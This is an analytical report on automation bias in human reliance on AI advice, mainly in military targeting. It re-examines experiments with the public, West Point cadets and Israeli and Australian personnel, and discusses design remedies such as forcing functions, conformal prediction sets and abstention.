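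Total civilian deaths can rise even when the average strike kills fewer civilians. Suppose that 20 strikes a year killed 10 civilians before the software came into use, and 50 strikes a year killed 15 afterwards. Total deaths rose by half, but deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The software might have made each strike safer and also made it easier to carry out more strikes, or both changes might have come from new orders and a different kind of fighting. Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but it too could change because commanders chose different targets or monitors got better at finding victims.

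To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in similar fighting. They cannot do this for Iraq and Syria, because Maven arrived there in the same month. The best test would use the military's strike logs to compare attacks in Somalia that used the software with otherwise similar attacks that did not, and would count civilian deaths from sources independent of the military.

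## Aircraft identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

Researchers without access to the military's strike logs can run experiments in which they know which advice is right. In two related experiments, participants tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, a much simplified version of the decision that the Vincennes and Patriot crews got wrong. The first tested about 9,000 members of the public, and the second 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

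### The task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from three features, namely the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, in which they learned whether each answer was right, they played ten test rounds:

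1. The participant has 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features is completely hidden.
2. A supposed team member recommends "friendly" or "enemy".
3. The participant sees the first answer again and either keeps it or changes it.

The researchers randomly varied the adviser in three ways. It was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and its advice was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

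The main measure was how often people switched answers, which they did 23 per cent of the time. A switch is not necessarily an error, since half of the advice was right.

Most of the public found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following an adviser. The advisers were no more accurate than guessing, but participants did not know that, and the description of a well-tested adviser gave them reason to expect better. Following wrong advice was a commission error, but it may have been a sensible choice.

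### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate how much they know. To test the idea, they built an index of AI background from familiarity with AI (40% of the weight), experience using it (40%) and a two-question quiz (20%).

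As expected, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for people with the lowest AI background to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent.

The fall is less certain than the rise. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index, and nobody scored above about 0.9. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at a score of 1. At 0.9 they give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no AI background. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the quiz. The raw averages also peak near the middle and then decline, so the rise and fall are probably real, but the data provide little evidence about experts.

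A lower switching rate does not in itself show appropriate reliance. For participants who did badly in the practice tasks, Horowitz and Kahn also counted the switches that corrected a mistake and those that spoiled a right answer. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This is better evidence of appropriate reliance than the hump, although it covers only part of the sample.

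Longoni's *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* found no such rise at the low end of AI knowledge. It reports that people who know less about AI are more open to using it, because it seems magical to them. Both findings could hold, since being open to using AI is different from acting on its advice. Longoni's effect also depends on whether a task seems to need distinctly human qualities, which sorting aircraft by wing shape may not. But if reliance does rise with a little knowledge before it falls, a short course that takes soldiers from no knowledge of AI to a little could make them rely on it more.

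### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment* gave the same task to West Point cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

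| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52 per cent | 77 per cent |
| AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Commission errors | 9.0 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Correct advice counted as rejected | 45.1 per cent | 44.4 per cent |
| Switched for a well-tested adviser | 11.7 per cent | 8.5 per cent |
| Switched for a poorly tested adviser | 11.4 per cent | 4.6 per cent |

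The two rows on errors and rejected advice cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The switching rows also include advice from humans. The switching rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables give overall rates of 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures.

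Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a poorly tested one, while the public barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets matched their trust to the evidence. Testing is a good reason to trust a real system, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, however they were described.

Skill alone could also produce this pattern. Let s be the chance that a participant's first answer is right and a the chance that the adviser is right, and assume that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

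a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s].

Suppose that participants expect a well-tested adviser to be right 90 per cent of the time and a poorly tested one 65 per cent. When a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time disagrees with the adviser, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the well-tested adviser is right and a 36 per cent chance for the poorly tested one, so the cadet should follow only the well-tested adviser. For a member of the public who is right 52 per cent of the time, the chances are 89 and 63 per cent, so it makes sense to follow both. The public could therefore have a good reason to ignore the description of the adviser, even if they know as much as the cadets about how to judge an AI system.

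### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues also report commission error rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets, about twice the rates in the table. These higher figures come from a regression, a statistical model that compares the groups while allowing for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. They differ from the rates in the table mainly because the two sets of figures have different denominators.

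| Rounds in the denominator | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) | 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent) |
| Only those with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 18.2 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Only those where wrong advice contradicted a right answer, estimated | about 35 per cent | about 10 per cent |

The 1,592 rounds include those in which the AI's advice was right, so nobody could make a commission error in them. About half of the advice was wrong, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the commission error rate. The regression used 870 rounds with wrong advice, combined from both groups.

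Even those 870 rounds include many in which no commission error was possible, because the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. The last row excludes these rounds, assuming that half of the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in practice. On that estimate, cadets whose first answer was right switched to follow wrong advice about one time in ten, and members of the public about one time in three. A commander would most want to know this rate, and the gap between the groups is wider than in the published figures.

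The figures for rejected advice have a more serious problem. About 796 of the public's 1,592 rounds should have had correct advice, yet Kahn and colleagues count 718 rejections, which would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count can be that high only if it includes rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, so the participant rejected nothing.

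Under the same assumptions as before, removing these rounds leaves about 304 real rejections in 382 rounds for the public, or 80 per cent, and about 30 in 59 for cadets, or 51 per cent. The cadet estimate could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low, because it depends on so few rounds. But it casts doubt on the conclusion that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, and on the paper's related finding that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice, as well as at resisting bad advice. The original data would show whether this is true, because they include each participant's first answer.

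### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but write that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) was less cautious and presented the result as a success for training. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

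The difference in errors is probably not due to chance. In a regression that accounts for each person answering several times, cadets' odds of a commission error were about 60 per cent lower than the public's. The plausible range is wide, from about 19 to 81 per cent lower, because cadets made only 20 such errors.

Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who can see the right answer need less advice. The regression includes the practice score, but five rounds are too few to measure skill well. Random guessing alone would have produced about four-fifths of the variation in the public's scores, so the regression can remove only a small part of the effect of skill. It also counts an error only when someone switches away from a right answer. This gave skilled participants more opportunities to make an error, which hides some of their advantage.

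In the nine-country results, people switched after AI advice about 1.1 percentage points less often for each extra practice round they got right, and women switched about 3.5 points more often than men. Cadets got 1.25 more practice rounds right on average than the public sample, and 28 per cent of them were women, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Together, these differences would lower cadets' switching by about 2.4 points, while the gap between the two groups in the summary tables is 9 points. But the practice score is a noisy measure of skill, which makes the estimated effect of skill too small. Corrected for the noise, the effect could be several times larger, possibly large enough to explain the whole gap.

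AI training does not seem to be the main reason cadets differed from the public, because neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted errors in the regression. Cadets also switched about as rarely for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), and both rates were a little over half the public's. Lessons about the weaknesses of AI would not explain why cadets resisted human advice too. The pattern looks like a general reluctance to change an answer, which could come from skill, from military training in making decisions or from the kind of person who applies to West Point.

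The timing of West Point's courses raises further doubts. According to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the introductory AI course that all new cadets now take began with the class of 2029, which arrived after the survey. Earlier cadets did learn something about AI. Grazier's *Embracing the Future* describes a compulsory first-year computing course that covers AI's strengths and weaknesses, and a later course for cadets not studying engineering or computer science. Instructors added a generative AI project to the first-year course in spring 2024. The surveyed cadets were nearly 23 on average, so most had probably taken the course before the project was added.

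The public also took the survey three years before the cadets, in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound, but participants also had to decide how far to trust an algorithm, and three years of using chatbots may have changed how people make that decision. If reliance on AI rises and then falls with experience, those years could have made the public more reliant or less, so a comparison made in a single year might show a wider or a narrower gap.

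Motivation is another possible cause. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the email took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious. Cadets can also expect to use such systems in their careers, while members of an online survey panel have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this explanation. In the studies it reviewed, automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and several studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the result.

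*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference to their performance. According to a summary of the paper, attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more of the AI's mistakes. The cadets were more sceptical than the public. They disagreed, by a margin of 6.9 percentage points, that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed by 26.6 points. But scepticism did not predict errors in the aircraft task, so it is at best a partial explanation of the cadets' results.

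Training remains a plausible cause, and the experiment is good reason to test it. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of cadets to a course on judging AI advice, then give the whole group the aircraft task. The two halves would be alike in skill, sex, motivation and the year of the survey, so a difference in errors would be due to the course. The test should also include sergeants and older officers, who do much of this work and may have had no AI teaching.

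### Silence, confidence and stakes

The experiment could not detect omission errors, the kind that FirstEnergy's operators made in 2003 when their alarms went silent. Participants who got no advice had no chance to change their answers, so there was no way to tell whether the absence of advice made them less careful. The experiment also could not show how often people change their minds without advice, which matters for interpreting the other results.

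Good results on commission errors may not carry over to omission errors. An officer who is good at rejecting bad advice could still miss an aircraft the system failed to flag. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors.

A participant who kept an answer may have distrusted the AI or simply felt sure, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not distinguish the two. Asking participants how confident they were before showing them the advice would help. Ignoring the AI was also not necessarily algorithm aversion. Its advice was right only half the time, while cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice, so a cadet who ignored every recommendation would have done better than one who followed them all.

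Misidentifying an aircraft in these experiments killed nobody, and participants were not held accountable for their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The stakes may also matter. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

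## Strike and shooting decisions tested on Israeli and Australian military personnel

Some researchers have tested decisions about killing people as well as aircraft recognition. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants whether they would approve strikes. In an Australian experiment, 81 trainee officers watched film of a stranger near their colleagues and decided whether to shoot.

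### Human or machine intelligence

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description from the University of Haifa, outlines an Israeli study in which participants judge target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because it is unclear who is responsible for an AI's mistakes.

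Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if the strike was likely to kill many civilians. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

The result counts against a common assumption in legal and ethical writing that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. Testimony from Gaza had seemed to support this assumption. One officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, and another, cited by The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Both accounts could be true without contradicting the experiment, because the officers in Gaza were short of time and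 under orders to produce targets.

The comparison also does not show whether participants would catch the software's mistakes. Suppose human analysts and a program each recommend 100 strikes, and 20 of each set are wrong. If officers approve 80 of the analysts' strikes and only 65 of the program's, they appear averse to software, but those 65 could still include 15 of the program's 20 wrong recommendations. Finding no automation bias in a comparison like this means only that people did not favour the machine over the analysts, and they may have trusted both too much.

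A preference for human sources is not necessarily a mistake either. An officer can question a colleague about a report, and may have learned from experience that colleagues are more reliable. For example, a participant might think a target is 95 per cent likely to be correct if it comes from an analyst and 90 per cent likely if it comes from software. The participant might require 80 per cent certainty when few civilians are nearby, and so approve both strikes, but require 92 per cent when many are nearby, and so approve only the analyst's. A small difference in trust would then matter most when expected civilian harm is high, which is the pattern the researchers found.

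According to the abstract Schneier quotes, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. But the gap in approval between the software's recommendations and the analysts' could close because people approve more of the software's good recommendations, more of its bad ones, or fewer of the analysts'. Only the first would clearly be an improvement, and experimenters can detect it only by using targets for which they know the correct answer.

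### Labels on a video feed

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used scenes with a known answer in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Their participants were training at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and almost half had taken a course in military ethics. Each played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Participants were warned in a briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

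Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. In half the scenarios, a person in civilian or military clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera, came out of a cabin and approached a soldier. In the others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels imitated software that draws a box around an object and names it.

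The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. What the person carried mattered much more. Dobos and colleagues publish the coefficients of their statistical model, which can be converted into percentages if the model is a standard logit, as is usual for such choices. The table gives these percentages for the person at the cabin, averaged over the two kinds of clothing.

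| Object and picture quality | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle, higher resolution | 93 per cent right | 94 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Camera, higher resolution | 29 per cent right | 32 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Rifle, lower resolution | 84 per cent right | 73 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Camera, lower resolution | 16 per cent right | 9 per cent | 20 per cent |

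On these estimates, participants shot the person with the camera about 70 per cent of the time even in the clearer clips. This is a worse result than the labels' lack of effect, and it is hard to reconcile with Dobos and colleagues' view that the right decision was fairly obvious. Participants may have mistaken the camera for a weapon, or seen the approach itself as a threat. A label that correctly names an object would help with the first problem but not the second, because it does not show what the person intends.

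The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The 81 participants made 972 decisions, which the analysis divides among four models. In the clearer camera clips, participants were right an estimated 3 or so percentage points more often with a correct label than with an incorrect one. If the three label conditions were equally common, the 95 per cent range for this difference runs from 10 points worse to 19 points better, so the experiment could have missed an improvement large enough to save many lives.

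The labels came closest to a statistically significant effect in the cabin clips with a poorer picture, where participants did worst without labels. The label coefficient for these clips is 1.77 times its standard error, below the usual cut-off of 1.96, although the published table marks a clothing effect as significant at an only slightly higher ratio of 1.80. But with eight label coefficients in the table, there is roughly an even chance that at least one would be this large by luck. Incorrect labels also appeared to help as much as correct ones, which makes luck the likelier explanation.

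Participants were right about 95 per cent of the time in the scenes with a passer-by, so correct labels could hardly have improved their accuracy, though incorrect ones could have lowered it.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels because they had been told the labels might be wrong, and because people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Dobos and colleagues see a risk that soldiers will rely too little on AI. But half the labels in the experiment were wrong, so participants lost nothing by ignoring them all. Ignoring them was appropriate, whether or not participants had worked out how poor the labels were. A fairer test of under-reliance would use labels that are right nine times out of ten and tell participants so.

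### When people cannot check for themselves

An experiment in which people had to rely on memory produced a very different result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed each of 135 participants eight images in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. The participant then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A talking robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer, then chose whether to fire a missile.

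When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent. If their initial accuracy was also 72.1 per cent in the rounds where the robot disagreed, they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. West Point cadets changed about one in ten of their right answers, according to the estimate from the aircraft experiment.

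Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but this was not enough to make them resist the robot. Confidence mattered more, as people who kept their answer had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 49 for those who switched. The Australian trainees could still see the scene when they decided, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the participants and the advice also differed. Holbrook's robot spoke, gestured and made facial expressions, and the experiment was not meant to imitate military procedure.

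An officer who approves a strike from a summary is more like Holbrook's participants than like the Australian gunner, because the officer has not seen the intercepted calls or the old satellite image and may have no independent memory or view of the target.

### What American officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior American officers which features of a military AI system would make them trust it. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of a new system in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, its accuracy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

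| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths, instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

The effect of civilian deaths is about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, nearly three times the effect of precision. This fits the Israeli finding that expected civilian harm makes personnel more cautious about software. One officer, however, wrote that civilian deaths were acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Whether China or another country had also adopted the system made no clear difference.

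These ratings are a weak guide to how officers would treat a particular recommendation. Officers taking the survey read how precise the system was and how many civilians it would kill, which an officer approving a strike can't know in advance. The questions were also about technology that Army forces use in battle, although Lushenko applies the results to strategic advice. An officer could distrust fully autonomous weapons and still approve a wrong target on a screen without checking it.

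In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses from senior officers and calls the group a convenience sample that does not represent the American military. In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a great deal to the mission. Results from cadets may therefore not apply to the older officers who approve strikes, and the junior staff who prepare the targets may not share the senior officers' caution.

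### From the experiment to the operations room

The Australian trainees watched at most about four minutes of film, whereas a targeting team works for days and handles far more cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. If a team of 20 had to process that many targets in a 12-hour shift, it would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each, including any checks.

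Fatigue could make those checks worse, but none of these experiments measured its effect. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Tired people might accept more recommendations to save effort, and might also miss more of what the software fails to flag. None of the experiments was designed to count these omission errors.

Rank also affects the decision. A study participant can refuse every strike without consequence, but an officer who does so may have to explain each refusal to a commander who wants more targets. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms under which their subordinates adopt AI, and that people sometimes trust a system because they see others use it.

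Expecting blame for civilian deaths gives an officer a reason to be careful, but it could also make the officer more likely to defer to a machine. Dobos and colleagues describe this second effect as "moral buffering", in which people defer because the machine lets them share the guilt if something goes wrong. Participants in an experiment have no deaths to feel guilty about, so the Israeli results can't show which effect is stronger in war.

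Long experience of a reliable system is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. About four of the 12 clips that each Australian trainee saw had incorrect labels, so the errors were common enough to notice. If a system were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, and a ten-minute check always revealed the error, an officer would spend more than eight hours checking for each mistake found. That is little time to spend on preventing a wrongful strike, but the officer would feel that nearly every check had been unnecessary.

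Rare errors are also hard to study. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the 972 decisions in the Australian experiment would have included only about 19 mistakes by the software, or one for every four participants. Researchers therefore make their systems err far more often than a real one should, so participants have more reason to distrust the advice than an officer would after months of good advice.

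A military exercise could come much closer to real conditions. Planners could have officers review 5,000 simulated recommendations with 100 known errors hidden among them, working under their usual commanders, at their usual pace and late into the night. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 833 hours, or roughly two long days for 50 officers. A hundred errors would be enough to estimate the share the officers caught to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few officers accounted for most of the misses.

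## What makes people check a machine's advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which they planted errors in a computer's advice to students using a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

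Half the students had an aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. The other half had only the gauges and map.

| Average number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
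| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41 per cent) | 0.2 (3 per cent) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 (65 per cent) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the clearest evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, because both groups faced the same six events. The aided group still did better overall. On average, each correct prompt reduced their missed events by about an eighth of an event, and each failure increased them by about half an event. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on more than about one event in five to do more harm than good. That calculation gives every event the same weight, which would be wrong in air defence, where one missed missile can matter more than a hundred routine tracks.

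Students guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors well. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots behaved similarly in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

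### Better aids and less careful users

People become less watchful as an aid improves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an aid's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A better aid can still leave fewer failures unnoticed in total. Suppose one aid fails 100 times in 1,000 cases and people miss 30 per cent of those failures, while a better aid fails ten times and people miss 80 per cent. They miss 30 failures with the first aid and only eight with the second, but they are badly prepared for each one.

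How hard the advice is to check also matters. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They suggested reducing users' mental load. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither harder tasks nor interruptions affected how often people made automation bias errors. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes in that experiment, so removing the alerts would have been a poor remedy.

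### Judging before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In one common version, people give their own answer first, so they cannot use the machine's as a starting point. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several versions on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

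On questions the AI got wrong, participants answered 49 per cent correctly without AI, 27 per cent with the forcing designs and 8 per cent with the ordinary designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a short wait may work about as well as asking people for their own answer first.

Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent. If the effects were the same with an AI that was wrong in one case in ten, forcing would prevent about 1.9 mistakes and cause about 4.5 in every 100 cases. It would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That is easily true of most air strikes, but may not be true of a routine change to a power grid.

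Experts face the same trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so this independence sometimes led them to reject good advice. Answering first took no extra time. But these radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

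People can also abandon their initial judgement once they see the machine's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong in one case out of three.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
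| AI wrong: own judgement, AI's assessment not on screen | 66.2 per cent | 36.8 per cent |
| AI wrong: decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43.2 per cent | 34.2 per cent |
| AI right: own judgement, correct in both cases | 35.1 per cent | 63.2 per cent |

The difference in the middle row is not statistically significant. People who judged first were much more accurate before they saw the wrong assessment, but lost most of that advantage afterwards. An organisation that asks for an early judgement should therefore keep it on record and send disagreements to someone else, rather than let the first person revise the answer.

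The members of the public and the West Point cadets in the aircraft experiments also answered before they saw any advice. Officers who see a recommendation first may make more commission errors than those cadets did.

Other forcing designs have had mixed results. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a compulsory ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when the interface imposed it only on users who rated their trust above 8 out of 10. An analyst who had to pause that long for each of 2,000 daily alerts would spend 5.6 hours a day waiting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

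### Probabilities and sets of possible answers

An officer can compare a calibrated probability with the action threshold. A prediction set instead lists every plausible answer. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage.

Suppose that a program estimates the probability that an aircraft is a fighter, an airliner, a drone or a helicopter. Its developers want 90 per cent coverage and have 19 test aircraft whose types they know. They take these steps:

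1. For each test aircraft, they subtract the probability the program gave to the true type from 1. A large result means a bad estimate.
2. They sort the 19 results from smallest to largest and take the 18th. Suppose that it is 0.80.
3. For each new aircraft, the program lists every type with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20 per cent.

If the program gives a new aircraft a 55 per cent chance of being a fighter, 30 per cent an airliner, 10 per cent a drone and 5 per cent a helicopter, the officer sees "fighter or airliner". If it gives the aircraft a 92 per cent chance of being an airliner, the officer sees only "airliner".

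The coverage follows from ranking the new aircraft's result together with those of the test aircraft. If the new aircraft comes from the same mix as the test aircraft, its result is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The set omits the true type only if that result takes one of the last two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, chance of happening.

The guarantee fails when the mix of aircraft changes, for instance when an enemy introduces a new drone or airlines change their routes at the start of a war. It also holds only on average across all aircraft. If 50 of every 1,000 aircraft are airliners, the program could leave "airliner" off the list for all 50, omit the right answer for another 50 aircraft, and still have 90 per cent coverage. The guarantee also does not apply to a selected group, such as the aircraft that look threatening enough to be referred to a commander.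 Developers can calibrate separately for airliners, but they then need enough test cases of each type.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The trial supports letting the size of a set show how uncertain the model is, but this comparison does not show that a set is better than a calibrated probability.

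*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no clearly defined best way to use a prediction set. The set "fighter or airliner" is a good reason to wait, but it does not show which is more likely. It also replaces the probabilities that the officer would need to apply an action threshold, so an interface should probably show both the set and the probabilities.

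### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation is meant to help a person find flaws in the machine's reasoning, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Marking the wing tip that led a program to label an aircraft a fighter might reduce over-reliance, because an officer can compare it with a reference picture in seconds. A page about someone's phone contacts probably would not, because checking it could take as long as building the case from scratch.

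A clearer display can help people check a machine's work faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants given a long record of each step missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence could do harm in a targeting room.

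### Passing hard cases to a person

A system can also abstain by giving no recommendation when its confidence falls below a set level. The person then starts from the evidence, without a suggested answer.

Abstention reduces errors only if people do better than the machine on the cases it passes to them. Suppose a program would get 900 of 1,000 cases right, but abstains on the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. It would have got 65 per cent of those 200 right and 70 wrong. Total errors fall from 100 to 70 if people get 80 per cent of the 200 right, but rise to 110 if they get only 60 per cent right.

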